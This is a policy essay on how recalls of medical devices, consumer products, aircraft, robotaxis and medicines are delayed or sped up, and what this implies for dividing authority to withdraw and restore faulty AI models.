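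Knowing when firms became aware of a problem would help distinguish these explanations, but the US car regulator did not require them to report those dates in the way the FDA does. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore inferred delay from the clusters instead of measuring it. *The Recall Decision Exposed* (Astvansh, 2022) has since provided a data set on the timing of car recalls, information the regulator did not have in a form it could analyse.

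*Before It's Too Late* uses a mathematical model of a manufacturer that cares only about profit. Such a firm will consider delaying a recall if it notices the defect early and if media coverage would hurt its sales more. A company has more to lose from bad publicity when most of a product's sales are still ahead, even though an early recall would also protect more buyers. Data from the car industry supported the model's predictions.

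### Reports that reach the regulator late

A regulator can shorten these delays only if it knows about the defect. Device manufacturers have 30 days to send the FDA required reports of harm and malfunctions. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) compares the date the manufacturer said it was notified with the date the FDA received the report, for 4.43 million reports received between September 2019 and December 2022. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the results.

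| Time from notification to the FDA's receipt | Reports | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days (on time) | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

About 600,000 reports, or 16% of those with valid dates, demonstrably missed the deadline. Two-thirds of these were more than six months old when they arrived. The late reports included 1,004 deaths. For the riskiest devices, 22.4% of reports were late, compared with 6.9% for the least risky. BMJ Group's headline figure of over 1.2 million late reports evidently includes those without a valid date.

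Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late reports, according to AHCJ, and many reports arrived in batches within a single month. Everhart thought that companies might be holding back the information, though perhaps not "in a nefarious way". Becton Dickinson, whose infusion pumps had many late reports, said that its reports were not delayed customer complaints. After an inspection in March 2020, it had reviewed two million service records and found events it had not reported.

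According to the company, the evidence had been in its files since as early as 2018, but nobody had recognised it as a safety problem, which is a different failure from concealment. A deadline that starts when the company becomes aware of a problem does little to address this failure, but an inspection can help. In The Conversation's *Recalls of medical devices and drugs are up*, Ball recommends sending a different FDA inspector to a factory each time, which he says would make inspections significantly more useful for less than $1 million a year.

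Everhart and colleagues did not measure whether late reports led to late recalls, and they could not identify patients who were harmed as a result. A manufacturer can recall a device promptly and still file its reports late. But late reports take away the FDA's chance to notice a pattern and press a reluctant manufacturer to act.

### Which of these reasons apply to AI developers?

No comparable figure exists for AI models. The known intervals for GPT-4o and Claude Code mostly start when the company introduced the fault, because outsiders seldom know when the company became aware of it. Comparing these intervals with the 90 days for medical products therefore can't show that AI developers are faster. The reasons for delay are easier to compare.

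Manufacturers' reliance on users to catch faults should carry over to AI almost unchanged. Donohue, who helped run the experiment with device managers, expects the same habit in any industry where several organisations handle a product and each can check its quality. AI products often pass through a developer, a software vendor and a hospital before they reach a doctor. If a note-taking program leaves out a patient's allergy, the developer can assume that the doctor reads every note before signing it. But an omission is hard to notice in a well-written note, and a doctor who has found the last 200 notes correct may read the next one less carefully.

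Waiting for the root cause may be less of a problem when the developer runs the model on its own servers. In the experiment, knowing the cause mattered partly because it made a recall seem cheaper. A developer can return to an earlier version without collecting anything, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day, and can restore the new version if the alarm was false. It can do this without understanding the fault, but it has to know which change to reverse, which was difficult with one of the Claude Code bugs.

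The three-day rule from Wowak's interviews is more practical for a hosted model than for a heart valve because rolling back a hosted model is easier than recalling a device. A developer could restore the previous version unless its staff showed within a fixed time that the new one was safe. The rule would suit models with a sound earlier version and few customers who depend on the latest improvements. It would not work for open weights or for copies on customers' machines, which the developer cannot roll back itself.

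Easy rollback should do less to reduce reliance on users to catch defects. Managers trusted doctors to catch them mainly because they expected less harm, and making it easier to act does not change that expectation.

Fear of going first could be stronger among AI developers than among car makers. If the same jailbreak worked on models from four companies, the first to withdraw its model would draw attention to the flaw and might lose customers to the other three. Many of them could switch within days, much faster than drivers replace cars. But a developer that sells to hospitals or banks might gain trust by acting first. The car study is weak evidence for either prediction because it inferred delay from recall clusters and measured the penalty in share prices.

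Early discovery of a fault may also encourage developers to wait. Users often notice a problem within days of a model's release, when most of its revenue is still to come. In *Before It's Too Late*, early discovery is one of the conditions under which a profit-seeking firm considers delaying a recall. However, AI developers replace their models much faster than carmakers do, so they have less time in which they could profit from waiting.

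Becton Dickinson's service records are much like the logs of an AI service. A developer may store thousands of conversations in which its model gives dangerous advice without any employee having read them. If a regulator asked AI developers when they became aware of a fault, it would have to say whether awareness begins when the conversation enters the logs, when an automated monitor flags it or when a person reads it. If awareness began only when a person read the conversation, a company could keep its recorded delays short by not reviewing its logs.

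## Who is responsible when a manufacturer and a hospital disagree?

Both can be legally responsible, but courts may take years to decide how much each should pay, and other hospitals may keep using the device in the meantime. In July 2017, a Seattle jury found fault with both the manufacturer Olympus and Virginia Mason Medical Center, where patients had caught drug-resistant infections after doctors treated them with an Olympus scope. Richard Bigler, the patient in the case, had died almost four years earlier. Olympus had recalled the scope before the verdict, but only after outbreaks at other American hospitals too.

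### What Olympus and the hospital knew

The device was a duodenoscope, a flexible tube that doctors pass through the mouth and stomach into the first part of the small intestine, for example to clear a blocked bile duct. It can cost $40,000, and hospitals clean and reuse it. The tip is hard to clean because it contains a small moving part, the elevator, which positions the doctor's instruments. In 2010 Olympus launched the TJF-Q180V duodenoscope. Its tip had a seal meant to keep bacteria out, and Olympus advertised the device as easier to clean.

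Many of the dates below come from the Los Angeles Times article *How a medical device maker kept U.S. hospitals in the dark*. The events of 2008 and 2011 became public later, in court.

| Date | Olympus | Virginia Mason |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Hears from a nurse in Oslo who is worried about cleaning inside the tip | |
| January 2011 | Receives a complaint about debris trapped in the tip | Makes the complaint |
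| June 2012 | Receives an engineer's report linking the design to an outbreak in Rotterdam | |
| January 2013 | Warns European hospitals but not American ones | Already has infected patients but does not know the source |
| Autumn 2013 | | Learns that seven patients with matching bacteria all had the same scope procedure |
| November 2013 | Reviews the hospital's cleaning | Finds the outbreak bacteria on two cleaned scopes |
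| February 2015 | Tells US customers about 95 complaints linking the scope to infections | |

In 2008 an Olympus employee advised against showing customers a transparent model of the tip of its scope because the model would make it "completely obvious" that the cleaning brush missed part of the elevator, according to an email that the hospital's lawyer filed in court (Mitchell 2017, *Declaration of Karin J. Mitchell in Support of Virginia Mason's Supplemental Briefing*). KFF Health News reported in *Judge Orders New Olympus Trial Over Superbug Death* that an executive wrote that he did not want to promote a special brush because it would weaken the claim that the scope was easy to clean. Olympus's opponents picked these emails out of thousands of pages, so they may not represent what most of its engineers thought, but they do show that some employees knew of the cleaning problem before the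 launch.

The Rotterdam report was a stronger warning. Olympus and the Dutch hospital had hired an engineer, Arjo Loeve, after 22 patients became infected. He concluded that blood and tissue could get trapped in the scope, and advised Olympus to investigate worldwide and recall all its scopes if it found similar problems. Susumu Nishina, an Olympus executive in Tokyo, dismissed many of the findings as unscientific. In February 2013 he told the company's US managers not to send American hospitals a broad warning, according to KFF Health News' *Widow Unleashes Court Fight Against Scope Maker Olympus Over Superbug Outbreak*. Some American hospitals had already asked about the European alert, and Laura Storms, an Olympus vice president in Pennsylvania, had been pressing colleagues in Tokyo to take a position.

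Storms later testified that she had told Virginia Mason's doctors, in substance, that there "were complaints". Andrew Ross, the hospital's chief of gastroenterology, said Olympus never mentioned Rotterdam or an outbreak in Pittsburgh. Both accounts could be true. Hearing that a product has had complaints gives a doctor much less to act on than hearing that 22 people in one hospital caught the same infection.

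### Was the hospital's cleaning to blame?

Olympus argued that Virginia Mason had not followed its cleaning instructions. The main evidence against this is *Endoscopic Retrograde Cholangiopancreatography–Associated AmpC Escherichia coli Outbreak* (Wendorf, Kay and colleagues, 2015), which found no lapse in the cleaning. Four of the researchers worked at the hospital, which had an interest in the answer, but the rest came from public health agencies and a research institute. The manufacturer's own review during the investigation also rated the cleaning above the industry standard.

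The hospital then sent its eight duodenoscopes to the manufacturer, which found critical defects in seven. The hospital had not noticed them, and three of the scopes had passed its leak test. Manufacturers offered no guidelines for routine servicing, so the defects were not clear evidence of poor maintenance. Some scopes still carried bacteria after the manufacturer had overhauled them, so the defects did not fully explain the contamination.

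Wendorf and colleagues identified 32 patients with the outbreak strain between November 2012 and early 2014, of whom 11 died during the investigation. Later counts reached 39 infected and 18 dead. Most of the patients already had serious illnesses such as cancer, so nobody knows exactly how many died from the infection.

From 22 January 2014 the hospital tested every duodenoscope after cleaning and held it for 48 hours until the result was clear. Over the next 16 weeks, 10 of 365 tests (about 3%) still found dangerous bacteria. *A quarantine process for the resolution of duodenoscope-associated transmission* (Ross, Baliga and colleagues, 2015) reports that the outbreak stopped and that the hospital had performed another 1,625 procedures by the time of the paper. The hospital also had scopes repaired and rearranged its cleaning area, so the quarantine may not be the only reason the outbreak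 stopped.

Staff could not tell by looking which scopes were dangerous, so the hospital quarantined each one for two days. About 97% of the tests found nothing dangerous. *Hospital joins suit against scope-maker*, in Healthcare Facilities Today, reports that the hospital had to buy more scopes and spent at least $1 million on the new process.

Virginia Mason was slower to tell the people affected. Bigler's widow, Theresa, learned of the outbreak from a newspaper in January 2015, a year after the quarantine began. When she called the hospital, it confirmed that a contaminated scope had probably caused her husband's fatal infection, according to Courthouse News's report on her complaint.

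### How the argument kept the scope in use

Olympus could attribute each outbreak to the hospital's cleaning, and each hospital knew only about its own patients. In Pittsburgh, an Olympus representative suggested that the hospital had the wrong automatic washer. The hospital bought an Olympus washer, which can cost about $25,000, and then found bacteria on another scope washed in it. In Los Angeles, Olympus told the FDA about "inconsistencies" in UCLA's cleaning, but UCLA officials said that none of the company's visitors had raised concerns with them. The company's salesman there said in court filings that he had not known about the earlier outbreaks.

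Blaming the cleaning was reasonable for any one outbreak. Wendorf and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which only 43% of healthcare centres followed all the cleaning guidelines. The explanation became less convincing with each new hospital affected, but only Olympus received complaints from all of them. It described the incidents as separate and unconnected in its reports to the FDA, which did not publish the hospitals' names. Olympus relied on cleaning staff to make up for a tip they could not clean reliably, much as device managers habitually rely on doctors to catch defects.

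The Los Angeles Times revealed the UCLA outbreak on 18 February 2015, and the publicity prompted action that years of reports had not. The FDA warned all US hospitals the next day. Olympus sent its own alert that month and new cleaning instructions in March. In May an FDA panel concluded that duodenoscopes, including those of other manufacturers, did not offer a reasonable assurance of safety. The panel still advised hospitals to keep using them because patients had no good alternative.

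Olympus started its recall on 8 January 2016, three and a half years after Loeve's report. It replaced the elevator mechanism in 4,436 scopes. Each repair was expected to take four days, and hospitals could keep using a scope until its repair was due, according to the American Hospital Association's *Olympus recalls duodenoscope model for safety modification*. The FDA classified the recall as Class II. Its *Class 2 Device Recall Evis Exera II Duodenovideoscope Olympus TJFQ180V* (2016) gives the cause as "No Marketing Application", so anyone searching the recall database by cause would find a licensing problem rather than a series of infections.

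Contamination continued after the repair. In December 2018, the FDA announced interim results from tests it had ordered duodenoscope makers to run, which found high-concern bacteria on 3% of cleaned scopes. *Uncovering the spread of drug-resistant bacteria through next-generation sequencing based surveillance* describes a 2020 outbreak at a Dutch hospital that was still using the TJF-Q180V.

### What the courts decided

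Bigler's widow sued Olympus and Virginia Mason in March 2015. The hospital then made its own claim against Olympus, and Olympus accused the hospital of negligence and libel. By the trial, the family and the hospital were working together against the manufacturer.

The jury rejected the claim that the scope's design was unsafe, but found that Olympus had failed to provide adequate warnings or instructions after making the scope, and that this had harmed the hospital. It put the hospital's damages at $25.4 million but awarded $6.6 million because the hospital had also been negligent, according to KFF Health News' *Scope Maker Olympus Hit With $6.6 Million Verdict In Superbug Outbreak Case*. The hospital had to pay Bigler's family $1 million.

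The finding of negligence is surprising, since investigators had found nothing wrong with the cleaning. Olympus had also criticised the hospital for leaving families to learn of the outbreak from a newspaper, and this may have influenced the jurors.

In January 2018 Judge Steve Rosen ordered a new trial because of the 2008 emails. Olympus had handed them over before the first trial, but they were in Japanese, and Olympus didn't point them out when the family's lawyers asked about tests in hospitals. Rosen called this a wilful violation and ordered Olympus to pay the family $250,000 plus its costs for the new trial. Mealey's (2018) reported that the new trial would have covered consumer law violations and punitive damages.

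Rosen also found that Virginia Mason had failed to give Olympus a spreadsheet of scope test results. Olympus told KIRO 7 that the data contradicted the claim that its scope was defective. So each side had withheld evidence that might have helped the other.

Olympus settled with Theresa Bigler and another widow in December 2018 for undisclosed sums, according to Drugwatch's *‘Superbug’ Outbreaks Lead to $85M in Fines, Possible Prison Time* (2018). No second jury decided whether the emails would change the verdict on the design.

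### Does the threat of liability speed up a warning?

The threat of a lawsuit or prosecution can push a company to warn its customers early. The Seattle jury accepted Olympus's design but still held the company liable for its warnings, so even a manufacturer that believes in its product has a reason to tell customers about problems with it. In December 2018 Olympus also pleaded guilty to selling duodenoscopes without filing required reports about three European outbreaks. It agreed to pay $85 million, compared with a gross profit of about $33 million on those sales, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Olympus Medical Systems Corporation, Former Senior Executive Plead Guilty to Distributing Endoscopes*.

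Based on these figures, and leaving aside lawsuits and lost trust, a company that cared only about profit would gain by staying silent if it thought the chance of paying the penalty was below about 39%. The penalty came six years after Rotterdam. Hisao Yabe, the executive who pleaded guilty alongside the company, received a year's probation and a $5,000 fine, according to Informa Pharma Intelligence's *Adverse-Event Reporting Failure Leads To Guilty Plea For Olympus, Exec*.

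Liability can also encourage denial. If Olympus had told American hospitals in 2012 that the scope's tip trapped bacteria, lawyers in more than 25 later lawsuits could have quoted the warning as an admission. Hospitals also worry that telling a patient's family about an infection may invite a claim. Olympus gave them another reason to keep quiet when it treated the hospital's public statements about the scope as an attack on its business and claimed libel.

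It is hard to tell which pressure mattered more at Olympus. Nishina's instruction not to warn American hospitals came two years before the Bigler lawsuit, and the 2008 emails are about sales and launch dates rather than legal risk. Olympus issued its first broad US alert after the newspaper report but before Bigler sued, so publicity explains the alert's timing better than that lawsuit does.

### When nobody disputes the fault

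#### Philips and its patients

Philips itself announced the fault that led to its 2021 recall of breathing machines, so the question was instead who had to find the patients and give them working machines. Healthcare Dive reports that Philips first disclosed possible risks on 26 April, in its quarterly results, and set aside €250 million. It did not start the recall until 14 June, so investors heard about the problem seven weeks before patients received any instructions.

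The recall covered between three and four million machines. An FDA official said that contacting patients was up to Philips's customers, meaning hospitals, other providers, retailers and distributors. But clinics that could find their patients had no replacement machines to offer. Philips could repair or replace machines but did not know who was using them, so it set up an online register and left patients to sign up. Not all patients could just stop using their machines, and Philips told certain users to talk to a doctor first. Nine months after the recall began, the FDA issued an order to notify patients, which addressed part of the problem.

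#### Getinge's heart pumps

The FDA left hospitals to decide whether to keep using Getinge's heart pumps. In May 2024 it advised them to move away from certain Getinge heart-support devices where possible, because it was not satisfied that the company had fixed repeated problems. The devices stayed on the market. A hospital with another supplier could switch at its own expense, but one without an alternative had to weigh a pump that might fail against having no pump for a patient in heart failure. A hospital that kept the pumps after this advice would also find it harder to blame the manufacturer alone for an accident.

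#### How long hospitals take to act on a notice

A recall notice can take weeks or months to reach the hospital staff who have to remove the device. People in the recall business told Healthcare Dive in 2021 that manufacturers mostly sent notices by post or courier, often to the wrong person. Joan Meléndez, who runs a company that helps hospitals track recalls, said the news could take months to reach the operating room, and that staff used recalled products in the meantime. She and others quoted sell solutions to this problem and gave estimates rather than measurements, so their accounts may describe the worst cases.

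The reasons they give are plausible, though. One notice can list tens of thousands of lot numbers, which staff must check against their stock. US rules require most devices to carry a unique code that would make this easier, but manufacturers do not have to use the code in a recall. Some hospitals receive the notice and do nothing. Michael Heyl, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, said that some customers refuse to return a product, stop using it or even reply. A manufacturer can therefore recall a device promptly and still have little control over how soon people stop using it.

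### How far this applies to AI vendors

AI vendors can blame users in a similar way. When a note-taking program leaves out an allergy, the vendor can point to the doctor who signed the note or to the hospital's settings, much as Epic pointed to Michigan's alert threshold. A vendor that built its product on another company's model can also blame that developer, so the hospital may have to argue with two companies. As with Olympus, only the vendor sees every customer's complaints.

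These disputes should be easier to settle for AI in one respect. Duodenoscopes wear differently, so a clean scope in one hospital proves little about a scope in another, but two hospitals with the same version and settings have the same program. A tester can run the recording of a consultation through it again to see whether it omits the allergy, though this may take several runs because the wording can vary. The test also requires the hospital to keep the recording and the vendor to keep the version. If the vendor updates the program during the dispute, it may fix the fault and remove the evidence.

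A product is also easier to withdraw during the dispute if the vendor hosts it. Olympus had to arrange the return of thousands of scopes, and patients would have lost a valuable treatment if hospitals had stopped using them all at once. If a vendor suspended its note-taking program, doctors could write their own notes until somebody tested it.

The law does less to stop a vendor from concealing problems when its AI is not regulated as a medical device. Prosecutors could convict Olympus because device law required it to report the infections. That law does not cover most note-taking programs, so a vendor could know that its program was leaving allergies out of notes at ten hospitals and tell no one without breaking it.

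## Which rules have produced fast withdrawal in other industries?

Olympus and its customers argued for years over a scope while it stayed in use. Other industries have withdrawn suspect products within weeks, days or hours, under rules that differ mainly in who has to act first. The manufacturer starts a Fast Track recall of a consumer product, regulators or airlines ground an aircraft, and a state agency can take away a robotaxi company's permit. By comparison, medicines usually stay on sale for years after the first reports of harm.

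### Fast Track: a reward for recalling early

Staff at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) normally investigate a suspected defect and make a preliminary determination that the product is substantially hazardous before negotiating a recall with the company. Under Fast Track, which began as a trial in August 1995, they make no such determination. In return, the company must stop selling the product immediately and be ready to start a recall within 20 working days. CPSC's *Fast Track Questions* says the company's plan must include an approved refund, repair or replacement and a joint news release.

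Companies want to avoid the finding because they fear that injured customers would use it in lawsuits, according to the CPSC Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Fast Track Recall Program* (2017). The agency's safety assessment also takes at most seven working days in Fast Track cases, compared with the 40 it allows for ordinary cases.

The auditors calculated that companies met the 20-day limit in about 96% of the Fast Track cases opened in fiscal years 2014 to 2016. CPSC's *2020 APR* (2021) reports rates between 95.9% and 99.1% from 2016 to 2020. The ordinary route is much slower. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020) found that 78 of 131 cases took more than three months just to reach a preliminary determination, and six took more than a year. The agency has since sped up, making nearly 91% of these determinations within 85 business days in fiscal year 2025, according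 to CPSC's *2025 Agency Financial Report* (2026). It then aims to agree on a recall or start warning the public within another 90 business days, so a case can meet both targets and still take about eight months.

These figures do not show that the reward caused the speed. The auditors found that in about 80% of cases, the company had stopped selling the product before the CPSC opened a case, and the agency counted these as taking zero days to stop sales. Companies that choose Fast Track may also have products with simpler faults, or less reason to dispute the faults.

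The 20 days also leave out any time the company spent deciding whether to report the defect. *Safe at Home* (2024), a report by the consumer group Public Interest Network, describes a woman who told the CPSC in May 2021 that her PowerXL juicer had exploded and cut her. The manufacturer recalled 469,000 juicers in June 2023, after 261 complaints. Even if the manufacturer had used Fast Track, the 20 days would have covered only the last few weeks of those two years.

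As with voluntary device recalls, some Fast Track recalls may have been unnecessary. The auditors measured speed but did not check how many recalls were needed.

### Aircraft: stopping before the cause is known

On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed all 157 people on board. Another MAX had crashed in Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189. Most of the world's aviation regulators grounded the aircraft within four days, before investigators had established the cause of the second crash.

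| Date in March 2019 | Decision |
|---|---|
| 10 | Ethiopian Airlines grounds its remaining MAX aircraft |
| 11 | China grounds the 96 in its airlines' fleets, and Indonesia follows about nine hours later |
| 11 | The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tells other regulators that the MAX remains airworthy |
| 12 | Singapore, Australia, Britain, the EU and many others suspend flights |
| 13 | Canada and the United States ground the MAX |
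| 18 | All 387 aircraft are out of service |

China's deadline for its airlines came about 28 hours after the crash. The regulators that acted first had little evidence beyond two similar accidents involving a new type of aircraft. IAA (2019) explained that Ireland stopped flights as a precaution because it did not yet have enough information from the flight recorder. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also called its suspension precautionary.

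The FAA, which had certified the MAX, waited for data. On 13 March, new evidence from the wreckage and more precise satellite tracking showed similarities between the two flights. FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) grounded the aircraft that day while investigators examined "the possibility of a shared cause". US law allowed the agency to make the order effective immediately, and objectors had 60 days to challenge it in court. The FDA, by contrast, must offer a hearing before it can require a device recall.

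Individual FAA engineers in Seattle had recommended grounding the MAX sooner, while the investigation was under way, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, as The Independent reported in 2023. One made a preliminary estimate that the chance of another crash was more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allow. News reports said managers had overruled the engineers, but AVweb pointed out that the inspector general's review described officials who wanted more detailed data before deciding. Officials were also frustrated that other countries had grounded the aircraft before anyone had data linking the crashes, according to Shepardson.

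The regulators that acted first turned out to be right, because the same flight-control software had contributed to both crashes. But they could not have known this on 11 March, and one correct guess does not show how often such a rule would ground a safe aircraft. The FAA acted two days later, and no MAX crashed in between. The US grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing about $20 billion directly.

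#### An airline that acted before the regulator

On the evening of 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Alaska grounded its 65 MAX 9s that night without waiting for an order. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day, including other airlines' planes, and later said it had acted "within hours".

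Alaska could ground its aircraft without Boeing's agreement or an explanation of the fault, because it controlled them and could fly some of its routes with other models. But it also decided when they were safe again. The next morning it returned 18 of them to service because mechanics had checked their panels during recent maintenance, then withdrew them again that day when the FAA said they might need more work. The aircraft stayed on the ground for about three weeks, until the FAA had approved a detailed inspection. Alaska and United both found loose parts on other aircraft, so the concern about the rest of the fleet was justified.

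### Robotaxis: one company runs the whole fleet

A robotaxi company usually develops the driving software and operates the cars, so it can stop every car or install a fix without asking a customer to do anything. An AI developer that runs its own service can withdraw or fix a model in the same way.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants permits for driverless cars and can suspend a permit immediately if the cars pose an unreasonable risk to the public. The DMV used this power against Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

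The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise first showed it a video that ended before the car dragged the pedestrian, and the DMV did not get the full recording until 13 October. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the whole video but had a poor internet connection, and that they had not told officials about the dragging. Half of the 22 days passed before the DMV had this crucial evidence, which only Cruise could supply.

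The DMV had no authority outside California, but Cruise paused its driverless cars across the country two days later. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after a similar collision. The recall had no immediate effect on safety because the cars were already off the road. Cruise estimated that without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A quick fix and a short pause might have satisfied a regulator concerned only with the software fault, but the DMV also had to decide whether it could trust the company's reports. Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

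#### Waymo and the school buses

A company that runs its whole fleet can install a fix quickly, but the fix may not work. In autumn 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, complained that Waymo's robotaxis were illegally passing school buses while children got on or off. Using cameras on its buses, the district counted 19 violations from the start of the school year. Waymo finished updating its cars by 17 November, but the district reported more violations after the company had told it about software changes. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were using the buses, but Waymo declined.

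In December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 cars, all of which already had the update. The school district had the evidence but could not order the cars off the road. The federal car safety regulator had been investigating since October and had not ordered Waymo to stop either. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened an investigation in January 2026. The recall date is a poor measure of how quickly the cars were withdrawn, because they kept running and the fault may have continued after the update.

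### Medicines: a median of six years

Regulators can suspend a medicine quickly if they think it is dangerous, but they usually have to weigh the harm against its benefits to other patients. In a systematic review published in *BMC Medicine* in 2016, Igho Onakpoya, Carl Heneghan and Jeffrey Aronson studied 462 medicines that companies or regulators had withdrawn because of side effects between 1953 and 2013. The median time from the first reported side effect to the first withdrawal in any country was six years, and for the middle half of the medicines it was between one and 15 years. The delay did not consistently shorten over the decades.

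Withdrawing a medicine in one country often had little effect elsewhere. Only 43 of the medicines were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country. By contrast, dozens of aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of China doing so.

Some of the six-year delay was unavoidable. The first report might describe a single patient with liver damage who was taking several drugs, and withdrawing every medicine after such a report would deprive many people of useful treatment. Even at withdrawal, the evidence in 72% of cases was only individual reports, not controlled studies. The review covers only withdrawn medicines, so it cannot show how many early reports were false alarms. Its six-year figure is not comparable with the 90-day average for drug and device recalls, which has a later starting point and includes many recalls of a single faulty batch.

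### What made the fast cases fast?

The times below have different starting points, so only the large differences mean much.

| Case | Starting point | Time to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX 9, Alaska Airlines | The panel blows out | The same evening |
| 737 MAX, China | The second crash | About 28 hours |
| 737 MAX, United States | The second crash | 3 days |
| Cruise in California | The dragging crash | 22 days |
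| Fast Track | The CPSC opens a case | Within 20 working days in about 96% of cases |
| Recall the CPSC has to order | The CPSC starts legal proceedings | More than a year in most cases |
| Medicines | The first reported side effect | Median of 6 years |

A visible event can prompt fast withdrawal, but it doesn't always. The crashes and the missing panel made it obvious that something serious had gone wrong, whereas the juicer complaints and the first reports about a medicine were scattered, and somebody had to connect them. Yet regulators left the MAX flying after its first crash, in October 2018. The FAA's emergency directive of 7 November warned that faulty sensor readings could force the aircraft into a dive, according to Business Jet Traveler, and it relied on pilots to deal with the problem. The second crash happened four months later. Fast Track cases can move quickly without a public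 accident because the company itself has reported the defect.

Alaska and Cruise could each stop a fleet with one internal decision, but withdrawal can also be fast with many operators. All 59 airlines that flew the MAX stopped within eight days. It probably mattered more that regulators knew who every operator was and could penalise any airline that kept flying. Nobody has a list of everyone who owns a given household product. By the CPSC's measure, companies had refunded, replaced or repaired only 32.6% of recalled units in 2020. The figure understates the effect of recalls, since people may throw a cheap product away, but a company can still start a recall on time while many of its products stay in use. Copies of an open-weight AI model can likewise stay in use after its developer withdraws it.

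When a regulator lacks the authority to stop sales before the cause of a problem is known, a company that resists can cause long delays. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can order a recall only after giving the company an opportunity for a hearing. The Government Accountability Office found that most such cases took more than a year and one took almost seven. The product generally stays on sale in the meantime unless the CPSC gets a court order. The CPSC can warn the public, but it must normally give the company at least 15 days to comment first. Public Interest Network's *Safe at Home 2025* linked ten deaths and 31 injuries to products whose makers would not agree to a recall.

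The power does not guarantee speed, since the FAA had it after the first MAX crash but did not act quickly. It has also moved slowly on a less dramatic fault in the MAX's engines, in which a safety device can let smoke into the cockpit, as happened in 2023. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reports that the inspector general was still urging the FAA to tell pilots about the risk and to monitor how long a permanent fix would take. Grounding the aircraft might have been an overreaction to this fault, but the FAA could have warned pilots without doing so.

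Fast Track is the only one of these rules that explicitly rewards companies for acting early, though the aircraft groundings show that regulators can act quickly without offering a reward. A reward is more useful for faults that only the company can see, because it gives the company a reason to come forward alone. Car makers, by contrast, seem to wait until a competitor has announced a recall. But the reward has to be worth more to the company than staying silent, and the auditors' figures suggest that most Fast Track users had decided to stop selling anyway.

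A company may also act early because it fears the consequences of waiting. In April 2025, 18 months after Cruise lost its permits, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox paused its driverless cars following a minor collision in Las Vegas. It recalled the software in 270 of them the next month. What happened to Cruise may have encouraged this, but stopping was also easy for Zoox, a small company that had no paying passengers to lose because it had not yet opened its service to the public.

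## How could authority over AI models be divided?

Withdrawing an AI model involves four tasks: detecting the fault, deciding whether it justifies withdrawal, carrying out the withdrawal, and restoring the model afterwards. One organisation need not do all four. In 2026 American lawmakers and companies proposed several ways of dividing the tasks, but none had become law by late November.

### Who is best placed for each task?

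Fault detection works best when many people can do it, because developers, deployers and outside researchers each notice different faults. They don't need each other's permission to look, but their reports have to reach someone who can act on them.

Whoever controls the machines has to carry out a withdrawal, but a law can require companies to keep the ability to do so. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to that effect, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on 23 July, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Companies earning at least $500 million a year from a very large AI system would have to be able to stop it from answering, suspend particular accounts and shut it down. Officials would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the service or moving customers to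 an earlier version. The bill covers companies that operate a model and offer it to others, so it might apply to a cloud host as well as to the developer. It has no exception for military systems, for which the administration's June 2026 memorandum requires nearly the opposite.

It is harder to say who should decide on a withdrawal, because the developer usually has the most evidence and also the most to lose. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to name, before an emergency, the people with authority to act and the evidence that should trigger action. They suggest a dedicated team modelled on the security centres that monitor company networks around the clock. Customers would also agree in advance on what to use if the model went offline.

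The same conflict of interest affects decisions to restore a withdrawn model. The developer gains from a quick return, while an official who allows one will get the blame if something goes wrong.

### A rule for when to withdraw

A simple calculation, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how much the choice of decision-maker can matter. Suppose a suspected fault is real with probability *p*. If it is real, leaving the model in use does harm worth *h* a day. Withdrawing the model loses benefits worth *c* a day, whether or not the fault is real.

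Leaving the model in use therefore costs *p* × *h* a day on average, and withdrawing it costs *c*. Withdrawal is the better choice when

*p* > *c* / *h*

If *h* is 100 and *c* is 10, the model should be withdrawn once the chance of a real fault exceeds one in ten. But a decision-maker who bears only some of these losses will use a different threshold.

| Whose costs count | Daily cost of withdrawal | Daily harm if the fault is real | Withdraws when *p* exceeds |
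|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody's | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |
| A developer that loses 8 and expects to pay for 20 of the harm | 8 | 20 | 0.4 |
| A regulator blamed for all the harm but only 1 of the lost benefit | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |

This developer keeps the model running when there is a 20% chance of a real fault, even though the expected harm is twice the cost of withdrawal. The regulator withdraws it at a 5% chance, when withdrawal costs twice as much as the expected harm. Both can make these mistakes while being honest and careful.

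A law could lower the developer's threshold to 0.1 either by making the developer expect to pay for 80 of the harm instead of 20, or by reducing its withdrawal loss from 8 to 2. Making the developer expect to pay for more of the harm also gives it more reason to hide the fault.

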